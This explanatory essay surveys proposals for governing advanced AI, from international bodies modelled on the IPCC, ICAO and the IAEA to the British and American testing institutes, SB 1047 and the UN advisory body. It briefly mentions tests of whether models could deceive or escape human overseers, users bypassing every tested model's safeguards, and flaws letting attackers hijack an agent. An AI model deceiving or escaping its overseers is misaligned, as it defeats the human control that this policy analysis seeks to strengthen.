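Two months after OpenAI's founders proposed their inspectorate, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight tasks that might need international effort. Four concern research and access: studying safety, building agreement about risks and benefits, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. Counting chips and inspecting data centres would not settle how dangerous AI is, make a model safer or give a poor country access to one. The other four tasks concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper, some of whose eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, sorted the tasks into four possible types of institution.

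### Four institutions

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to prevent it. The main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but an AI commission would have much less science to summarise. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while Ho and colleagues found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might also try to influence the findings. They can review the IPCC's key documents line by line, but any change must agree with the underlying scientific report. An AI commission would have less research to rely on, so it would find government pressure harder to resist. Ho and colleagues suggest that less formal advisory panels might keep up with the technology better. The United Nations later created a scientific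 panel on AI.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor whether they did. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Monitoring could be as light as self-reporting under the Paris Agreement or as intrusive as inspecting data centres, though governments are less likely to agree to intrusive checks. Ho and colleagues admit that international standards take a long time to write, whereas a frontier model can be outdated and widely available within a year. They also doubt that every important country would join. A small group of countries could decide faster but might find it harder to recruit others later.

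A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy, commission or develop advanced AI for people whom commercial developers serve badly. It might, for example, pay for a medical assistant in a language with few paying customers. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, similarly funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. The collaborative could also use its models to find and repair security flaws in power grids and other infrastructure. But a model good enough to find those flaws could also help someone exploit them, so wider access might increase the danger, a problem Gavi doesn't face with vaccines. Ho and colleagues add that access alone may achieve little in places without good internet connections or trained staff.

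An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to developers' models, so that they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. The precedents are CERN and ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor. Unlike CERN, however, the project would depend on companies for what it studies, because the most advanced AI models mostly belong to them. A researcher with full access could copy a model's weights, and one who could only send it questions might still learn enough to imitate it. Sending questions is enough for some kinds of testing, but researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings. The project might also draw safety experts away from the companies that most need them, so Ho and colleagues propose joint appointments.

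### Why one institution might not do all four jobs

Ho and colleagues suggest that the commission and the safety project could naturally be combined, and that the collaborative could also do safety research. They do not argue for keeping the institutions apart, but the difficulties they describe are good reasons not to put everything in one organisation.

The commission needs members from many regions if governments are to trust its findings, but the safety project may need to restrict its membership to protect the models it studies. A single organisation that tried to do both with the same members would probably do one badly.

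Scientific advice could also suffer if it led directly to sanctions. If one organisation both assessed the dangers of a type of model and restricted trade in it, a government whose leading company made such models would have a strong reason to fight the assessment. The IPCC limits this problem by not recommending which policies governments should choose.

The collaborative and the governance organisation would also have conflicting aims, because one would spread powerful AI and the other would restrict it. If they merged, the organisation would have to regulate its own products, but it could offer access to AI as a reward for obeying the rules, as the IAEA does with nuclear assistance. Two separate bodies could agree to make the same offer, but each would depend on the other to keep the agreement.

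### Certifying countries instead of companies

The following month, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out the regulatory part in much more detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) has almost the same name as the forum Erdélyi and Goldsmith had proposed, but it would be far stronger. It would examine how each country regulates AI and certify the countries that met international standards. This is called jurisdictional certification because the certificate goes to the country, not to a company or a model.

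Each country's own regulator would supervise its companies and could respond quickly to a violation. Developers would not have to open their models to foreign inspectors. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that some countries used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and they want to avoid a repeat with AI. A country that lacked the experts to supervise its companies could ask the IAIO to do it.

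To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them. Member countries would refuse to import goods that contained AI from uncertified countries or relied on it anywhere in their supply chains. They could also withhold specialised chips from those countries. National laws would impose these restrictions, so the IAIO would not need the power to punish anyone.

The scheme excludes military and intelligence systems. Trager and colleagues defend this by pointing out that private companies lead the field. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, against about $3 billion from the US government. They also did not want civilian rules to wait for arms control, which tends to be slow. But the exclusion leaves a large gap, because a government could escape the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

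In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start the organisation and use their markets to attract the rest. The full report expressed hope that governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. That was very optimistic, given that governments took almost three years to get from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to an approved statute for the IAEA.

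### A country that fails certification

Suppose a country has one successful AI company, which sells $2 billion of services a year, 70 percent of them in IAIO member countries. The law requires the company to test its models for dangerous abilities. But the regulator has six employees and has never examined a model, so the IAIO refuses to certify the country.

If members then banned the company's services, it could lose $1.4 billion in annual sales. If a carmaker in a member country used the company's software, it would have to replace the software or stop selling the affected cars in member countries. The company could keep its existing chips but would struggle to buy more. If a competent regulator cost $50 million a year, the government would have a strong reason to pay for one and ask for a new assessment.

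Some members might prefer to keep buying the company's cheap services. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that ignored them would risk losing its own certificate. Countries would then have to organise themselves to avoid punishing a rule-breaker, whereas they usually have to do so to punish one.

The pressure would be much weaker if the company made 90 percent of its sales at home and the country produced its own advanced chips. A ban on its exports to members would then cost it at most $200 million, and withholding chips would achieve little. Certification would therefore work better against countries that depend on foreign customers and suppliers than against a large AI power with a big domestic market. Such a power might still join to keep access to foreign markets, but the other members could not easily force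 it to.

A ban on AI imports would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but a customer can use a foreign model over the internet or download its weights. A regulator may not be able to tell which model a finished product contains, although developers can add digital marks that help trace a file's origin. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trade controls would have to improve to deal with software. Withholding chips is a more practical sanction, as long as members control the supply.

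### How aviation and finance bodies apply pressure

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, shows how a body without the power to punish can influence governments. It sets minimum standards, audits how well countries oversee aviation and publishes the results. National authorities decide what to do about countries that fall short. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight does not meet ICAO standards, it can prohibit that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the requirements for obtaining them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

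The FAA makes its own assessments of whether countries comply with ICAO standards. Its *IASA Results Definitions* place countries that comply in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2. A country may fall into Category 2 because it lacks the necessary laws or because its aviation authority lacks expertise and resources. The six-person AI regulator in the example would fail for lack of expertise and resources.

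The FAA (2022) reported that two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies in their safety oversight, while 90 percent of the countries with a rating now met the standards. However, the FAA removes inactive countries from its list. Some may have stopped flying to the United States instead of improving, which would raise the percentage without making anyone safer. The FAA was also assessing its own programme, and aviation safety might have improved for other reasons. The figures are encouraging evidence that market access can influence governments, but they do not measure how much of the improvement it caused.

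Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization audits countries, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that break its security rules. Even a ship from a compliant country may face delays and costly inspections if it has called at a non-compliant port. The proposed ban on products with uncertified AI in their supply chains would likewise affect companies in certified countries.

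The FATF applies pressure through finance. It examines a country's laws and whether officials carry them out, judging the results against 11 desired outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" list or a more serious "black" list. Listing a country gives foreign banks a reason to check its transactions more closely or refuse them, which can make ordinary trade slower and more expensive. Many countries that are not full members still follow FATF standards because, as Ho and colleagues note, they consider it in their own interest.

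Aviation and finance have checkpoints because an aircraft must land somewhere and an international payment usually has to pass through a bank. An AI model may have no such checkpoint, since governments could place legal duties on cloud companies and app stores, but those duties would not cover a model that people downloaded and ran themselves.

### Whether aviation is a better model than nuclear inspection

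By 2026 some advocates of a global body were arguing that it should resemble ICAO more than the IAEA. Nuclear technology began in secret government programmes and depends on scarce materials. AI, like air travel, is a commercial service that many people already use and most governments want to grow. Safety rules can help such an industry if they give customers confidence and spare companies from meeting different requirements in every country.

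Advocates also point to the 1944 conference in Chicago that produced ICAO's founding treaty. The United States wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never fully settled the dispute, and countries later negotiated landing rights in separate deals. But the delegates agreed on common standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Governments might similarly agree on how to test AI models and report accidents while continuing to argue about chip exports. Aviation also keeps accident investigations separate from lawsuits, so that pilots and airlines can report near misses without fearing that the reports will be used against them in court. AI developers might be more candid under the same protection.

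This is a good case for using aviation as a guide to reporting and routine safety, but it is less convincing for catastrophic risks. Aviation authorities can learn from millions of flights and ground a type of aircraft after a crash, but a regulator could not recall every copy of a published AI model. There is also no agreed test that shows a frontier model to be safe. If governments left chip exports out of the agreement, as the Chicago precedent suggests, they would give up the sanction most likely to make jurisdictional certification work. A body modelled on aviation could therefore be easy to join but have little influence over a reluctant country.

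### One laboratory for the world

Certification would let companies continue to build frontier AI under supervision, but Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, wanted to stop them. They thought it would be too late to examine a system after training, because it might develop dangerous abilities during training. Their consortium, created by treaty, would run the only laboratory in the world permitted to train advanced models, and it could abort a training run at any sign of danger. Everyone else could still build smaller or specialised systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud.

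Member countries would require cloud companies to block large training runs and would check one another's enforcement. Later they would keep a directory of advanced chips and withhold chips and chip-making equipment from countries that stayed out. The paper suggests prohibiting outside runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one-twentieth of what GPT-4 required. Completing a run of that size in 100 days would take about 290 chips, compared with 29,000 for 10²⁶ operations. Those 290 chips would draw only about 0.4 megawatts, so inspectors could not rely on unusual electricity use to find them. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect to lower the limit as training becomes more efficient, which would make illegal runs even harder to detect.

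The laboratory would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more powerful systems; otherwise it would stop and wait for new discoveries. Its first products would probably be specialised tools for scientific work such as medical research, and all members would share the results. This would give smaller countries a reason to join, since they have little influence over the companies now building AI.

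Security would be extremely strict. Sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, and scientists could go to prison for disclosing secrets. Even safety research could be dangerous if it leaked, because a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model might also make the largest models much more powerful. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a huge project can keep its secrets. This is a poor example because Soviet spies inside the project passed on information about the bomb's design.

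Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. As an alternative, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would somewhat reduce security and control. They leave aside whether governments could agree to the ban.

The most serious objection is that the plan would concentrate too much power. If it worked, one organisation would control the world's most advanced AI and every competitor would be illegal. Suppose the laboratory built a system that could break into almost any computer network. Its managers, the host country or a group of members might take control of it, and nobody else would have a comparable system to defend themselves. The secrecy that kept out thieves would also make such abuse hard to notice. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could join the ban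 while only a few took part in the most sensitive research, which would leave most members dependent on the good faith of those few.

*Taking control* (2023), which also recommends the consortium, argues that it would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. If that oversight worked, it would be better than leaving the decisions to a few companies. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify how members would vote or who could overrule the laboratory's managers. The companies at least compete with one another, and national governments can regulate them. Several laboratories in different countries would provide some protection if no single government controlled them all. Cihon and colleagues warned in 2020 that a failed central institution could hinder its replacement. That danger would be especially great if the institution's founding treaty prohibited alternatives.

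### The prediction of a regime complex

The search for a single institution had faded by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper instead predicted a regime complex, a collection of institutions with no leader, like the one Tallberg and colleagues had found. Climate policy already works this way. Countries make commitments under several treaties, the IPCC assesses the science, the Green Climate Fund provides money, and cities and banks have formed their own coalitions.

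The Carnegie Endowment gives three reasons to expect the same for AI. Governments need to make progress on several problems at once, such as understanding the technology, sharing its benefits and regulating its military use, and different institutions can specialise. These problems also need different participants. A scientific assessment may need almost every country, while an agreement about advanced chips might need only the few that make them. Finally, governments can begin with voluntary standards and informal agreements, without waiting years for a treaty.

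The paper also identifies two disadvantages. First, institutions without a common head may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and it becomes hard to hold any government to account. Second, forum shopping becomes easier, and dissatisfied countries may set up rival institutions. The paper uses cyberspace to warn how fragmented governance can become when major powers disagree. The United States has favoured leaving the internet largely to companies, the European Union has emphasised individual rights, and China has insisted on state control. Even elections to lead the UN's telecommunications agency have become increasingly contentious.

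A regime complex is more plausible as a prediction than any of the single-body designs, because governments can build one piece by piece from institutions they already have. The case for it is a good argument against one organisation for every AI problem, but a weaker one against a single organisation for one problem. The IAIO, for example, could certify countries' rules for frontier developers while other bodies dealt with military AI and access for poorer countries. The MAGIC laboratory would be much harder to include, because its monopoly depends on every country with enough chips accepting the same ban.

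Catastrophic risk is the hardest problem for a regime complex to handle. A country could join a scientific panel and a development fund, sign several declarations, and still let its companies train a dangerous model without supervision. The Carnegie Endowment recommends negotiating shared principles early and including rivals where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to its AI summit in November 2023. These steps would reduce confusion and mistrust, but they would not stop the training run unless the country was also bound by at least one agreement with serious penalties for breaking the rules.

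## Testing institutes in place of national regulators, 2023 to 2025

An international inspectorate would need competent national partners, but in 2023 governments had little ability to test frontier models themselves. Britain and the United States decided to build that expertise first. Each created an institute that could examine AI models and advise the government, but could not force a company to hand over a model or delay its release.

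### Britain tests before it legislates

Rishi Sunak explained the British decision in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) complained that only AI's developers were testing its safety, while competing to build the best models quickest. He did not want them "marking their own homework", and he thought only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he would not "rush to regulate", because he did not see how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

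Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view overly bleak in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), because researchers had already done a great deal to map AI's social and ethical risks. He was right about known harms such as biased decisions, but Sunak had a better case on frontier models, whose abilities surprised even their makers. Still, Sunak's argument only justified waiting to write detailed technical rules, since Parliament did not need to understand the models to give government testers a legal right to examine them.

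The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the taskforce's first purpose was to help Britain build and adopt AI. In June Sunak shifted its focus to safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had warned against a race to build artificial general intelligence. On 2 November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair and its researchers as the first staff.

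The mission of the UK's AI Safety Institute was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four subjects for the institute's first tests: whether a model could help someone commit a cyberattack or make a weapon, how it might harm society (through bias or manipulation, for example), how easily users could break its safeguards, and whether it could deceive or escape its human overseers. The institute would also do its own safety research and pass information between companies, governments and academics.

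The same document rules out any regulatory role. The institute would not declare a system safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, repeated in a letter to a House of Lords committee that the institute was not a regulator (Donelan, 2023, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Not certifying models was technically sound, because tests can miss an ability that users later discover. The institute called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight", according to techUK (2024), and kept the details of its methods secret so that nobody could manipulate the results.

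Britain's institute had generous funding for a new research body. The government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money. A 2024 estimate put the total at £400 million. Britain's existing regulators, which were supposed to handle AI in their own fields, had received £10 million to improve their skills.

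### The American institute

The Biden administration announced its own institute on 1 November 2023, the day before the British launch. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. The new institute would evaluate the most advanced models, help develop testing standards, and find ways to authenticate AI-generated content. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer.

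Congress gave NIST's AI Safety Institute much less money, appropriating $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. The institute could also draw on NIST's other scientists and on a consortium, which had about 280 members a year later, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. But a consortium's advice can't replace staff who can spend weeks looking for ways to make a model fail.

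For a while the United States had one compulsory measure that Britain lacked. Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above its threshold and the results of their safety tests. The government could learn about a very large model without the developer's consent, but it could not stop the release. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, which left the American institute, like the British one, dependent on companies' cooperation.

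### Access by invitation

Sunak announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share. A company could keep this promise by letting testers send questions to a finished model, or by giving them the weights months before release. The companies had made the promise to the taskforce, and the government could say only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute.

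In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. According to a summary of the report in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the British institute before release, and only Google DeepMind had. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. The report may have been incomplete, because companies and testers often keep work on unreleased models secret. That secrecy is a weakness of voluntary testing, since the public could not tell whether the companies had kept their word.

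The British testers produced useful results. In May 2024 they published tests of five unnamed models from major developers. Some of the models could answer chemistry and biology questions at about PhD level, but they struggled with university-level hacking exercises. Users could get around the safeguards of all five with simple techniques. The institute also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Ritchie and colleagues report that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said Britain had built a testing body that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". His company was among those being tested, so his praise shows that the testers were competent and easy to work with, but not that they were strict enough.

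The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as non-binding. The two institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings in November and December. Politico's April account therefore no longer described every company.

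Neowin's *The U.S. AI Safety Institute will have early access to new models* noted that Google had not signed an early-access agreement. It also argued that access to Meta's Llama models was not a concern because Meta published them. But Meta cannot recall a model once it is published, so the institute would need early access to it even more than to a closed model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. That summer, it told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a safety commitment it had made in 2024. The institute could still look for faults that Google could correct by updating its service, but it could no longer warn about them before the public used the model.

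Later in 2025 OpenAI described a more successful case, in which American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could have taken control of the computer session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company wanted the flaws fixed as much as the government did. Voluntary testing is much less reliable when a finding would make the company lose a product or several months of sales.

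### Two attempts to create a body with powers

American legislators tried in 2024 to create oversight that did not depend on AI companies' consent. In April four senators, the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King, published a framework for reducing extreme risks from AI, focused on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those fields.

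The framework would have required companies selling or renting large amounts of computing power to vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would have had to notify the authority of a covered training run and protect the model against theft. They would also have needed a licence to release the model, though not to train it, with conditions that depended on the risk.

The senators left open who should issue the licences and gave Congress four options:

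| Where to put oversight | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A committee of several agencies, like the one that reviews foreign purchases of American companies | It could combine expertise quickly | AI would be no member's main job |
| The Department of Commerce | It had NIST's testers and enforced the export controls on chips | It also promotes American business |
| The Department of Energy | Its national laboratories had supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets | It had little experience of regulating software companies |
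| A new agency | It could concentrate on frontier AI | Congress would have to build and fund it from nothing |

In December the group, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill that would have put a review office in the Department of Commerce. Congress ended two weeks later without voting on it, and Romney retired from the Senate. Because the bill came so late, its failure is weak evidence of what Congress thought of the design.

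California came closer to passing a law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a covered model, be able to shut the model down, and take precautions against catastrophes such as a mass-casualty attack or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. The first version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have certified their compliance to the division each year under penalty of perjury. The division would have received reports of safety incidents and issued guidance, but it would not have licensed models.

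The bill came to cover models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The Tony Blair Institute observed in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) that the cost threshold spared start-ups and academics, though it would cover fewer models as training became cheaper.

In August, after criticism from Anthropic and others, legislators removed the division. They kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve changes to the threshold and rules for auditors but would not supervise companies day to day. Developers would send their compliance statements to the state attorney general, no longer under penalty of perjury. To seek a fine, the attorney general would now have to show that harm had occurred or was imminent, not just that a company had been careless. The bill still required developers to hire an independent auditor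 every year, but enforcement would fall to lawyers with many other responsibilities and would depend mostly on what they could prove after something had gone wrong.

The legislature passed the weakened bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not distinguish between models used in high-risk settings and those used for something trivial. He wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do, though he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

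Newsom's first objection applies to any fixed threshold, but the bill allowed the state to revise its threshold from 2027. His second would be a good objection to a law about biased hiring, where the harm depends on how an employer uses the software. It is weaker against a law about weapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if its owner sells it as a writing assistant. Neither objection was to the board, so the veto is poor evidence that a state regulator could not have worked. The amendments are better evidence on that question, because they removed the division before the bill reached him.

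### New names in 2025

The British government renamed its AI testing institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, and would no longer address bias or freedom of speech.

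Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, which was not quite true, because its founding document had listed biased outputs and discrimination among its first subjects for testing. But the institute was still working on the danger that people might lose control of AI. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, the government said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, was more worried about the new ties to defence. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warned that frontier models had security flaws that could threaten national security when governments used the models.

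The American change went further. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S* (2025), he said that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

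Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission under another name. The tests did continue, as MacKenzie's view suggests, but Carvao is right about the purpose, because a body that lobbies against other countries' rules is unlikely to become the partner an international regulator would need. In both countries a minister changed the institute's priorities with an announcement, which would have been harder if a law had defined its job.

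### Whether the tester should become the regulator

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models. After it won the July election, the press reported that it planned a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory and give the institute more independence from ministers. The plan raised the question of whether the institute should also enforce the new rules.

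The Tony Blair Institute argued that Britain's AI Safety Institute should not become a regulator. In a September 2024 paper written with academics including Robert Trager, it recommended that Parliament establish the safety institute as an independent technical body, like the National Physical Laboratory. The body would develop tests, promote international standards and support outside auditors. Companies cooperated with the safety institute because they trusted its expertise, and the think tank feared that they would be less open with an enforcer. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it.

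Someone would still have to enforce the rules. The paper suggested relying on existing regulators and perhaps creating a specialised one later. In the meantime, the institute could report publicly on whether companies complied, and ministers could impose penalties based on its evidence. This compromise partly defeats its own purpose, because if a tester's report can lead to a fine, a company has almost as much reason to be guarded with the tester as with a regulator. The paper recognised that leaving penalties to ministers also invites political pressure.

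ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, would give the institute the powers of a regulator. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to present plans for reducing the risks and shutting the system down. Cloud companies and data centres would need the second if their computers could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. The third would cover applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that did not significantly increase the model's abilities.

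About 320 Nvidia A100 chips at their rated speed would exceed the computing licence's limit, yet they would need more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. A low limit makes it harder to hide a large run by splitting it among several sites, but the regulator would have to license many data centres that could not train a frontier model on their own.

ControlAI would also ban some abilities in models of any size. Developers could not build AI that surpassed people in general tasks, escaped its assigned environment, or improved other AI systems. They would also need a convincing argument that a system would remain under control before building it. A security board could order a shutdown, and in another version of the plan the regulator could also withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue offenders under criminal law. These bans would cover small but dangerous models, which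 a compute threshold misses, but they would be difficult to apply. Read literally, the ban on AI improving AI could stop an engineer from using a coding assistant to correct a few lines of training software.

ControlAI proposes an independent US agency outside the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate its commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Staggered terms would make it harder for a new president to redirect the agency the way Lutnick redirected the institute. Company fees might fund the agency.

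ControlAI argues that the British government has already promised to move the institute from an advisory to a statutory footing. But a statutory body does not have to be a regulator, and the Tony Blair Institute had recommended a statute to protect a body that only tested and advised. ControlAI's stronger argument is that the companies' commitments remain voluntary. A licensing authority could refuse to consider a model until its testers had enough access, so it would not have to rely on being trusted.

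In July 2025, Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a separate regulator for frontier developers. They would keep the institute as a source of expertise within government, much as the National Cyber Security Centre advises on computer security. They also favoured separation because the Trump administration might treat British regulation of American models as overreach. If it did, an institute with no part in enforcement might be able to keep working with American companies.

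Their regulator would be principles-based, meaning the law would state what a company must achieve and let it choose the method. A developer would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect its models from theft, and give relevant information to the regulator, its business customers and users. If a company's tests showed that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company might remove the dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse such requests, or restrict who could use it. The regulator would judge whether the remaining risk was tolerable, and could act against the company if it was not.

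This is easier to keep up to date than a list of approved techniques, but it gives the regulator wide discretion. Companies would want to know what "intolerable" meant before they spent $100 million on a model. Ritchie and colleagues would limit the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or within a factor of ten of the largest model yet trained, and would adjust that scope as the technology changed.

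Any British regulator would also have limited power over foreign companies. A developer that disliked the rules could withdraw from Britain, a much smaller market than the European Union, and keep selling the same model elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute doubted that fines would have much effect on large companies, or that Britain could block a release worldwide by itself. Ritchie and colleagues therefore wanted the duties to follow commitments that companies had already made and rules they already faced in Europe. Companies would then be less likely to leave, but Britain could demand little that they had not already accepted.

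A separate regulator with its own legal right to information, advised by the existing institute, seems the best of these designs. Companies could still bring problems to the testers informally, and the regulator could require access when they did not. But the separation would work only if both bodies had enough specialists. Labour had been in government for a year without introducing its bill when Ritchie and colleagues published their proposal. They suggested that ministers might fear losing investment, particularly from American companies.

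## A United Nations panel in place of a global agency, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak had taken a plan for a global AI watchdog to Washington in June 2023, but the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park that November did not create one. Governments began a series of summits instead, and the United Nations asked a group of experts how the world should govern AI and whether that required a new agency. In September 2024 the group said that a new agency was not needed for the time being. By the end of 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, and China was setting up a separate organisation in Shanghai.

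### The summits after Bletchley

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable general-purpose models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They agreed to identify shared risks, study them together and develop policies to address them, though each country could classify and regulate the risks in its own way. The declaration set no deadlines and required no reports, so a government that did very little afterwards would not clearly be breaking it. It was still useful because the two leading AI powers had accepted the same description of the danger.

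The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This was the most specific promise of the early summits, but each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. Governments also agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model significantly helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

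The Paris summit of February 2025, the third in the series, paid more attention to investment, jobs and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed its main statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States refused, as did Britain, which had started the series. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The next summit, in India in February 2026, emphasized development, and a summit in Barbados took up global oversight that November.

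The summits also produced a network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The members compare their methods and sometimes run the same tests on the same model. In an early trial, British, American and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Under any international safety standard, a model might therefore pass in one country and fail in another. The network can help to solve this problem, but it cannot demand access to a model or stop a release. In late 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done.

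### Why the UN's experts did not recommend an agency

In October 2023 António Guterres, who had already welcomed the idea of an agency, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. According to the United Nations, it had 39 members from 33 countries. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Their terms of reference allowed them to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency.

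The interim version of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), published in December 2023, put off choosing an institution because the members wanted to decide first what work needed doing. They had studied the IAEA, the civil aviation and climate bodies and several others, and thought none could be copied exactly. They listed seven functions, from watching for new risks, which needed the least authority, to holding states to agreed norms, which needed the most.

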